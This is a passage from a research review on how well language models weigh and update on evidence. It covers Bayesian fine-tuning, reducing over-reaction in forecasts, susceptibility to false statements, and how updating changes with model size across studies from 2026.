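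In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) studied contradictions directly by training very small models, with 26 million parameters, on documents in an artificial language. Translated into English, a document might state three times that a well's reading is high, then once that it is low, and then ask for the reading. The right answer is always the latest value. Liao and Liang varied the number of times the old value appeared, from 3 to 16, and the amount of text between the update and the question.

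In every training document, the latest value was also the rarest. A model could therefore learn "choose the latest" or "choose the rarest" and never be wrong. All 75 trained models answered at least 99.9% of ordinary test questions correctly. To test which rule the models had learned, the researchers kept one copy of the old value and changed all the others into the new one. The new value was still the latest, but the old value was now the rarest, so a model that goes by rarity should shift towards the old value.

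For one type of training document, three training runs that differed only in their random seed produced models that the change pushed towards the old value in 10%, 48% and 98% of test documents. The training text was consistent with more than one rule, so the seed determined which one the model learned. On average, though, models trained with more repetitions of the old value shifted towards the rarer value more often, in 48% of test documents after training with 3 repetitions and 96% after training with 12. These models had learned to favour the less repeated value, whereas the ordinary models that Kurfalı and Östling tested gave repetition too much weight.

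The training text reliably determined when the models learned to look up the right value. They took fewer than 1,000 training steps when the old value appeared 16 times, but about 6,000 when it appeared 3 times. Until then, they copied whatever value was at a certain distance from the end.

The models and the language in the experiment are far simpler than real ones, but the result suggests that a model could do well on a benchmark of changed facts without having learned to prefer later evidence. Suppose the household replaces its pipe, and three emails then quote the new, clean result while the old one appears only once. A model that has learned to choose the rarest value could give the old result, even if it had answered every earlier question about changed facts correctly.

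### Learning from an ideal reasoner

Retraining tests more directly why a model updates poorly. If further training makes the model update much better without changing its architecture, the architecture was not the cause.

In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (2026), Qiu and colleagues trained models to recommend flights. A simulated customer has fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and is then told which one the customer wanted. The researchers trained one copy of each model to imitate a program that applies Bayes' rule to the choices so far and recommends the best flight on that evidence. They trained another copy on the flights the customer actually wanted.

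Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined these models, mainly the versions of Gemma 2 9B, in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*. The copy trained on the Bayesian program's recommendations agreed with that program in 84% of cases, and the copy trained on the true answers did so in 69%. The original model's rate of agreement was close to the 33% expected from guessing.

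Training on the Bayesian program's recommendations works better than training on the correct answers, although the program picks the customer's favourite only 81% of the time even in the fifth round. A likely reason is that the correct answer partly depends on preferences the customer hasn't yet revealed, so a model trained on correct answers sees many sensible recommendations marked wrong. The program's recommendations always follow from the available evidence. However, agreement with the program is a measure that favours the copy trained to imitate it.

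Shuffling the first four rounds made no significant difference to either trained copy, even though both still have a causal mask. Under Bayes' rule, the order of independent evidence should not matter.

To see whether the models had learned more than a pattern of answers, Tsvilodub and colleagues used probes to decode the models' beliefs about the customer. They then altered those beliefs, for example by replacing part of a model's states with the average states from conversations in which the customer clearly cared about price, and checked whether the recommendation changed exactly when the Bayesian program's would. The copy trained on the program scored 0.77 on this test, and the copy trained on true answers scored 0.52, which is near chance. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. The first copy therefore uses something like a belief about the customer when it makes a recommendation,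 although imperfectly.

Its remaining errors seem to come mostly from inaccurate beliefs. When the researchers used its decoded beliefs to calculate the best flight exactly, agreement with the Bayesian program rose only from 84% to 86%. For the other copy, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so that copy contained useful information that it didn't use when choosing flights.

They also restricted attention in two ways to see how the first copy combines the rounds. Agreement fell to 56% when information could only pass from one round to the next, as in a running update, and to 68% when the model could only gather the evidence from all rounds at once. Neither route is enough alone, but the model depends more on the second. This fits Li and colleagues' suggestion that models reread the evidence instead of keeping a running count.

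### Training away over-reaction

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, trained Qwen3-32B to stop over-reacting to recent numbers. In their first task, the model sees 40 values of a series and forecasts the next two. Each value is a fraction $\rho$ of the previous one plus random noise:

$$x_t = \rho\,x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

The best forecast of the next value is $\rho x_t$. If $\rho$ is 0, past values don't help predict the next one, so the forecast should always be 0. If $\rho$ is 1, the forecast should equal the latest value.

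The researchers measured how much the model revised its forecast of a value after seeing one more number, and compared the revision with the remaining error. Before training, when $\rho$ was 0, the outcome fell an average of 4.6 points below the new forecast for every 10 points the model had raised it. When $\rho$ was 1, the shortfall was 2.6 points. Telling the model it was a sophisticated rational investor did not help. Explaining the bias and telling the model to avoid it reduced the shortfalls to 4.4 and 1.5 points.

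Gao and colleagues trained on about 30,000 examples with the mathematically correct forecast as the target. The shortfall on new series from the same six processes then fell to 0.7 points or less and was no longer statistically significant.

This measure makes the trained model look somewhat better than it is. A revision is the difference between the latest forecast and the one made a step earlier, and the trained model's forecasts two steps ahead were still poor. With $\rho$ at 0, they should all have been 0, but they averaged 6.0 with a standard deviation of 12.1. Random errors in the earlier forecast make the revisions larger without making them more related to the outcome, which brings the measured shortfall closer to zero.

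The one-step-ahead forecasts are better evidence that the training worked. The correct forecasts for each process have a known standard deviation, $20\rho/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, and a model that reacts too strongly to the latest value makes forecasts that vary more than this.

| Persistence ($\rho$) | Correct standard deviation | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0 | 18.9 | 4.0 |
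| 0.2 | 4.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.4 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.6 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 14.8 |
| 0.8 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 25.9 |

Before training, the model reacted almost as strongly to meaningless numbers as to moderately informative ones. Afterwards, the strength of its reaction depended on how informative the numbers were. Training therefore improved how the model weighed evidence, at least within this family of series.

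The second task was to forecast monthly returns for large American companies from their previous twelve months. No formula gives the correct forecast, so Gao and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on actual returns from 2001 to 2011 and tested it on 2016 to 2024. Before training, an extra percentage point of return last month raised the forecast by 0.39 points. After training, it lowered the forecast by 0.12 points, while the actual return was about 0.05 points lower. Training therefore appears to have replaced a large over-reaction in one direction with a smaller one in the other, although the figure for actual returns is uncertain. The forecasts also became more useful, going from pointing slightly in the wrong direction to pointing in the right one.

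### Weighing evidence or solving one task

A model that has learned to weigh evidence should adjust when the quality of the evidence changes. The flight experiments test this by making some of the customer's choices random, so that they contradict the others. The Bayesian program became less certain after such choices, but the decoded beliefs of both trained copies remained too confident, as if the customer's choices were still fully reliable. Tsvilodub and colleagues suspect that their probes partly explain this, because they trained the probes only on conversations without random choices. But the models had the same limitation, and their training rewarded only the choice of flight, not the level of confidence.

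There is little evidence on whether the effects of retraining transfer to other tasks. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested the flight models only on flights, and note that less structured tasks might give different results. Gao and colleagues call their method generalizable, but they trained a separate copy of the model for each of their two forecasting tasks and did not test either copy on the other task. It is therefore unknown whether a model that has learned to discount noise in an artificial series would also discount it in share prices, let alone in two letters from a laboratory.

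Other training studies give mixed results. In BeliefTrack, reinforcement learning on number rules partly carried over to circuits, but both tasks involve ruling out explanations from a list. Training Qwen3.5-4B on formal arguments did not make it better at revising everyday conclusions. When Ma and colleagues trained a model to resist pressure from users, it also became less likely to accept good evidence, so it had learned to keep its answers more than to distinguish evidence from pressure.

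A stronger test would, after training, change how reliable the evidence is. Researchers could tell the flight model, for example, that the customer clicked the wrong flight in the second round, or that a colleague made half of the choices. The first message should make the model ignore the second round, and the second message should make it give every round less weight. A model that has only learned to combine five reliable choices could not be expected to respond correctly to either message.

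## Comparisons across model sizes

The evidence conflicts on whether larger models update better than smaller ones. Imran and colleagues found that larger models update more consistently with Bayes' rule. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) found that larger models change their beliefs less when they read documents. In the coin test of Samanta and colleagues, larger models often moved their estimates too far towards 0 or 1.

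These studies used different evidence and different measures of updating. They also compared models that differ in more than size.

### Agreement with the model's own probabilities

As in the example of Shakespeare and Austen, Imran and colleagues compare the update that a model's own probabilities imply with the update it makes. Their *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* is the correlation between the two:

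$$\text{BCC} = \operatorname{Corr}\left(\Delta_{\text{expected}},\, \Delta_{\text{observed}}\right)$$

GPT-4o wrote the test material. It covers ten categories, such as novelists, each with at least five candidates, 20 remarks and three introductory conversations. Combining every pair of candidates with every remark and conversation gives 6,460 comparisons. The researchers ran them on *base models*, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The table shows two models from each of the five families.

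| Model | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Update slope | Highest slope that noise allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.477 | 0.351 | 1.54 |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 0.595 | 0.329 | 0.93 |
| Pythia | 0.21 | 0.505 | 0.340 | 1.33 |
| Pythia | 12 | 0.681 | 0.396 | 0.85 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 | 0.594 | 0.295 | 0.84 |
| Falcon 3 | 10.3 | 0.688 | 0.352 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 | 0.658 | 0.381 | 0.88 |
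| Llama 3 | 8 | 0.739 | 0.457 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.667 | 0.390 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 0.743 | 0.482 | 0.87 |

Across all the models tested, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of model size. The coefficient itself never exceeds 0.743 in the table.

The slopes mostly rise with size as well, but all of them are below 0.5. At Llama 3 8B's slope of 0.457, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 has the effect of a ratio of $9^{0.457}$, or about 2.7. A household that updated like this would raise its probability from 0.50 to 0.73 after the laboratory's report, when it should raise it to 0.90.

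In four of the families, the larger model moved in the expected direction in 74% to 76% of comparisons. The larger GPT-2 model did so in 68%. Some of the misses hardly matter, because GPT-4o was instructed to produce some remarks that favour none of the candidates. The expected update for those remarks should be close to zero, so its direction means little.

An earlier study by Fluri and colleagues found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suspect that this result was due to the study's measure, which scored the size of the error. If a model gave every word the same probability, its expected and observed updates would both be zero, so it would show no error on this measure, whereas correlation would not reward it.

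### How much of the shortfall could be noise

The measured slopes may be too low because the expected updates are inaccurate. The probability a model assigns to a remark depends on its wording as well as its meaning. For example, a model might assign the phrase "subtle irony" a higher probability after one author's name than another's for reasons unrelated to who would enjoy irony. Such differences spread out the expected updates without affecting the observed ones, which lowers the slope of the fitted line.

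The correlation puts a limit on this effect. If $b$ is the measured slope and $r$ the correlation, and the errors in the two updates are unrelated to each other and to the true values, the true slope lies between $b$ and $b/r^2$. The upper limit assumes that all the scatter around the line comes from noise in the expected updates. For Llama 3 8B it is

$$\frac{0.457}{0.739^2} = 0.84$$

Even at that limit, nine-to-one evidence would have the effect of about 6.3-to-one evidence. The last column of the table gives the limit for the other models. The limit is below 1 for the larger model in every family, so this kind of noise cannot explain all of the larger models' under-updating.

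Noise could, however, account for the whole rise in slope with size. In every family, the limit is lower for the larger model than for the smaller one, so if noise caused all the scatter, true slopes would fall as models grew. Noise probably causes only part of the scatter, but the case that larger models under-update less is still much weaker than the case that their updates line up better with their own view of the evidence.

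Imran and colleagues found that slopes were lower for remarks the models considered less probable, which is a clue to the cause. The remarks range from two words to more than 30, and long ones are almost always improbable because each added word multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Longer remarks also leave more room for quirks of wording, which could explain the lower slopes. But the same pattern would appear if models really gave too little weight to long remarks, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

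### A fitted decline and the figures that do not match it

Naphade's dataset, GroupQA, contains 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. GPT-4o wrote them on 95 topics. Naphade searched Google for the "yes" and "no" versions of each claim, kept the most relevant paragraph from each page, and had two models label which side the paragraph supported. This produced 15,058 documents, about nine per question.

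He defines *plasticity* as the average distance that a model's probability of "yes" moves when it reads the documents:

$$\text{PL} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|p_i^{\text{after}} - p_i^{\text{before}}\right|$$

For ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, tested on 100 questions, he fitted the curve

$$\text{PL} = 0.180\,x^{-0.097}$$

where $x$ is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives 0.147 at 8 billion and 0.119 at 70 billion. That is a decline of about a fifth for a model nearly nine times as large, and the curve explains only 47% of the variation between models.

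The text of the paper reports a far steeper decline. It gives a plasticity of 0.075 for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B, and calls the smaller model about ten times as volatile. These figures don't fit the curve, but they nearly match how much each model's average probability of "yes" rose with the documents. DeepSeek's rose by 0.078, from 0.551 to 0.629, and Llama's by 0.007, from 0.681 to 0.688.

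The change in an average probability doesn't show how much the individual probabilities changed. If one probability rises from 0.30 to 0.70 and another falls from 0.70 to 0.30, each moves by 0.40, but their average stays at 0.50. Elsewhere, the paper gives the average rise for Llama-3.1-70B as 0.074, ten times the other figure, with a margin of error of 0.084.

The rates of changed answers are also evidence against a tenfold difference. Llama changed its answer on 12.1% of questions and DeepSeek on 17.1%. The average for the Gemini 2.5 model in the study rose only from 0.640 to 0.641, but it changed the most answers, 21.5%. Qwen3-32B, less than half Llama's size, changed the fewest, 10.4%. The fitted curve is therefore the better evidence that movement declines with size, and it shows only a modest decline.

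A model that changes its estimate less isn't necessarily under-updating. The average question came with 4.5 documents for "yes" and 4.7 for "no". If five documents favour one side and four the other, and each has a likelihood ratio of 3 for its side, the correct combined ratio is only 3. A small model that changes its estimate a lot on such evidence may be making a larger error than a large model that moves less.

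### Documents that all disagree

Another of Naphade's experiments is a better test of stubbornness. On 200 questions, he gave models only documents that opposed their initial answer, adding more until the answer changed, up to a maximum of ten. In one condition the documents were all different, and in the other they were a GPT-4o model's paraphrases of a single document. The last two columns show the average number of documents needed in the cases where the answer changed.

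| Model | Changed, different documents | Changed, paraphrases | Documents needed | Paraphrases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |

With different documents, the 70-billion-parameter model changed its answer 4.7 percentage points less often than the 8-billion-parameter model, a gap that chance could easily produce with 200 questions. When the larger model did change its answer, it needed fewer documents. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that size makes models much more rigid.

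All four models changed their answers more often after paraphrases than after different documents, although a paraphrase adds no evidence. With only one or two texts, different documents changed Llama's answers more often than paraphrases did, but this reversed as the number grew. However, the average question has fewer than five documents on each side, while Naphade could generate as many paraphrases as he needed. He may have run out of different documents for some questions before the model changed its answer. Paraphrases also took more attempts to change an answer, which fits this explanation.

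Models changed their answers less readily if they had first read one document from each side. Different documents then had more effect on Llama than paraphrases did, as they should, but this did not hold consistently for the smaller models. Larger models may be better at recognising repetition, though the evidence comes from a single large model. Llama was also slightly (3.5%) more likely to keep its initial answer when the document supporting that answer came first.

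Naphade also asked Llama which document would change its answer most if he removed it, then removed each one to check. The model named the right document for 26% of 200 questions. With about nine documents per question, guessing would be right roughly 11% of the time. Asking a large model which evidence mattered is therefore much less reliable than measuring its updates.

### False statements and stray words

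Increasing a model's size can reduce one kind of excessive change in its answers while increasing another. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied *contextual entrainment*, a model's tendency to favour a word because it has already appeared in the context. They had models complete factual sentences such as "The capital of Germany is" after a false statement that the capital is Munich, a single random word such as "Telescope", or a true statement on a related or unrelated subject.

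Language models give every possible next token a raw score called a *logit*. Across seven Cerebras-GPT models, a false statement raised the logit of the false answer by 9.69 in the smallest model (111 million parameters) but by 2.30 in the largest (13 billion). A random word raised its own logit by 0.82 in the smallest model and 1.97 in the largest. Kukreja and colleagues fitted power laws to both trends and found exponents of −0.33 for false statements and +0.22 for random words. The exponents had the same signs in six Pythia models.

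The difference between two tokens' logits is the log odds of one against the other, so it is more useful than either logit alone. The next table gives the log odds of the right answer against the misleading word.

| Misleading text | Smallest model, before and after | Largest model, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | 0.97 → −5.53 | 2.10 → 1.03 |
| Random word | 6.27 → 5.54 | 10.42 → 8.24 |

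The false statement turned the smallest Cerebras model's slight preference for the right answer into odds of about 250 to 1 against it. The largest Cerebras model still favored the right answer by nearly 3 to 1. Most of the improvement came between the smallest model and the one with 1.3 billion parameters. The false statement lowered the log odds of the right answer by 6.50 in the smallest model, 1.11 at 1.3 billion parameters and 1.07 at 13 billion. In the Pythia models, the drop kept shrinking as size increased, from 2.16 at 410 million parameters to 0.77 at 12 billion.

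A random word has no bearing on the capital of Germany, so it should not change a model's belief about the capital. The largest model over-updated more than the smallest, shifting by 2.18 compared with 0.73. The largest model was still far less likely to answer with the random word, because it started with a much stronger preference for the right answer. "Worse" in the title refers to the size of the shift, not to the final answer.

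This shift may also not be a change of belief. Base models predict text, and writers often repeat words, so a higher score for "Telescope" may be a sensible guess about the next word, unrelated to any belief about Germany.

### Stronger knowledge or weaker updating

Larger models might resist false statements because they know the facts better. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, contradicted 3,462 facts in 19 ways. A false claim about the capital of France could appear as a plain assertion, as hearsay, as a command to remember it or in the tone an adult uses with a small child. For each model, the researchers kept only the facts it answered correctly without seeing the false claim. They counted a model as following the claim if it then accepted the false answer and rejected the true one.

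In the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models followed false claims less often. The instruction-trained Qwen3 models followed them at a high rate at every size from 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. This size range is narrower than it seems, because the largest model uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

Du and colleagues suggest that larger models store more knowledge and so have stronger priors. If so, proportional updating would itself make larger models switch answers less often. A contradicting claim with a likelihood ratio of 9 should overturn an answer held with probability 0.80 but not one held with probability 0.98. We therefore can't tell from switching rates alone whether a model kept its answer because its prior was well founded or because it failed to update.

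Wording affected the models in only partly sensible ways. On average, they gave more weight to claims attributed to an authority, and less to claims containing "might" or reports of what someone's brother believes. But they also gave extra weight to commands and child-directed speech, which add no evidence. The differences in weight between broad categories of wording grew with model size in Gemma 3 and the instruction-trained Qwen3 models. Those categories mix useful signals with matters of style, so the growing differences could reflect better judgement of sources or greater sensitivity to phrasing.

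Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, wrote multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct, so that differences in knowledge would not affect the comparison. They tested whether a model's belief stayed consistent as the text continued. Consistency did not improve with size alone, but it did improve with further training on code and mathematics. The models with that training also made more logical errors in their visible reasoning.

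Larger models do seem to be better at updating as instructed. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes simulated trials in which models give probabilities of conviction over three rounds. Large models accurately followed prescribed rules that depart from Bayes' rule, including the economists' rule with separate weights for the prior and the evidence, but small models did not follow them consistently. These results don't show which rule a large model applies when none is prescribed.

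### Why correlation, slope and movement can disagree

A simple identity connects the two measures that Imran and colleagues report:

$$\text{slope} = \text{correlation} \times \frac{\text{spread of observed updates}}{\text{spread of expected updates}}$$

where spread is the standard deviation. A larger model can therefore have a higher correlation and a lower slope, provided its updates are small enough compared with what its own probabilities imply. This happened in GPT-2. From the smaller model to the larger, the correlation rose from 0.477 to 0.595, but the ratio of spreads fell from 0.74 to 0.55 and the slope fell slightly with it. In Pythia the ratio fell from 0.67 to 0.58, yet the slope rose because the correlation improved by more. The larger Pythia model moved less for the evidence it saw and still updated more correctly by both measures.

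Naphade's measure is in percentage points, so a model with stronger priors will move less even if its slope is the same. It also averages over mixed sets of documents, which may warrant little movement. A decline in plasticity with model size is therefore compatible with slopes that rise, fall or stay constant.

A correlation doesn't measure the size of updates, so a model can overshoot and still have a high correlation. The larger models in Samanta and colleagues' coin test overshot, but they also told the coins apart more clearly, which would raise a correlation. Similarly, when Igoe and colleagues showed models scientific findings, every model updated upward on average after supporting findings and downward after opposing ones, but the sizes of the updates differed substantially between models that read the same findings in the same order.

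AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), an article about the experiments by Geng and colleagues, reports that in long reading tasks, more capable models often changed their beliefs more as they read more text. The apparent conflict with Naphade's curve is probably due to the material. A book by one political figure mostly argues in one direction, while GroupQA supplies short paragraphs on both sides. A model that takes in more of what it reads should change its beliefs more after the book and may hardly change them after the paragraphs. However, nobody has calculated how much the book should change them, and a more capable model is not necessarily a larger one.

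### Generation, training and reasoning

A newer model can do about as well as an older one that is much larger. Llama 3 with 1.2 billion parameters has a coefficient of 0.658 and a slope of 0.381, while Pythia with 12 billion has 0.681 and 0.396. The correlation of 0.906 is calculated across old and new families together, so it does not isolate the effect of size, although the coefficient also rises with size within each family in the table. Cekinmez and colleagues' results on positional bias show that newer models are not better in every respect.

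*Post-training*, the training that turns a base model into a useful assistant, can change how a model updates even when its size stays the same. Du and colleagues compared base models with instruction-trained versions of the same models and found that the base versions usually followed false claims at least as often. The main exception was Qwen3-8B, whose instruction-trained version followed them about 18 percentage points more often than its base version. Naphade's main comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of training, because DeepSeek-R1-8B was trained to write out its reasoning and Llama-3.1-70B was not.

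Among commercial models, the developer may matter as much as size. When Luo and colleagues gave models documents with wrong answers, the GPT and Claude models kept their own answers most often, while Gemini behaved more like the open models. Jeripity Venkata, however, concluded that a model's response to a false document depended more on whether it had already answered than on which model it was.

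In the coin tests of Li and colleagues, written reasoning brought belief weights close to the correct value, while greater model size did not. Naphade found almost no benefit from reasoning, which shifted average probabilities by less than half a percentage point. One reason could be that disputed web pages can't be weighed by counting, as coin flips can. He also asked for step-by-step reasoning after the model had answered, and models tend to stick to answers they can see in the context. His conclusion that reasoning merely justifies the existing answer may therefore depend on that timing.

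The tests also leave large gaps in the range of sizes. Tests of the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient stop just below 15 billion parameters, tests of contextual entrainment stop at 13 billion, and both cover only base models. Du and colleagues stop at 30 billion, and Naphade's curve stops at 70 billion. Li and colleagues go up to 397 billion, but their three largest models use only 10 to 22 billion parameters for each token. Companies do not disclose the sizes of the leading commercial models, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size. To isolate it, researchers would need one family of models trained on the same data, with base, instruction-trained and reasoning versions at every size, and would need to record each model's log odds before and after the evidence.
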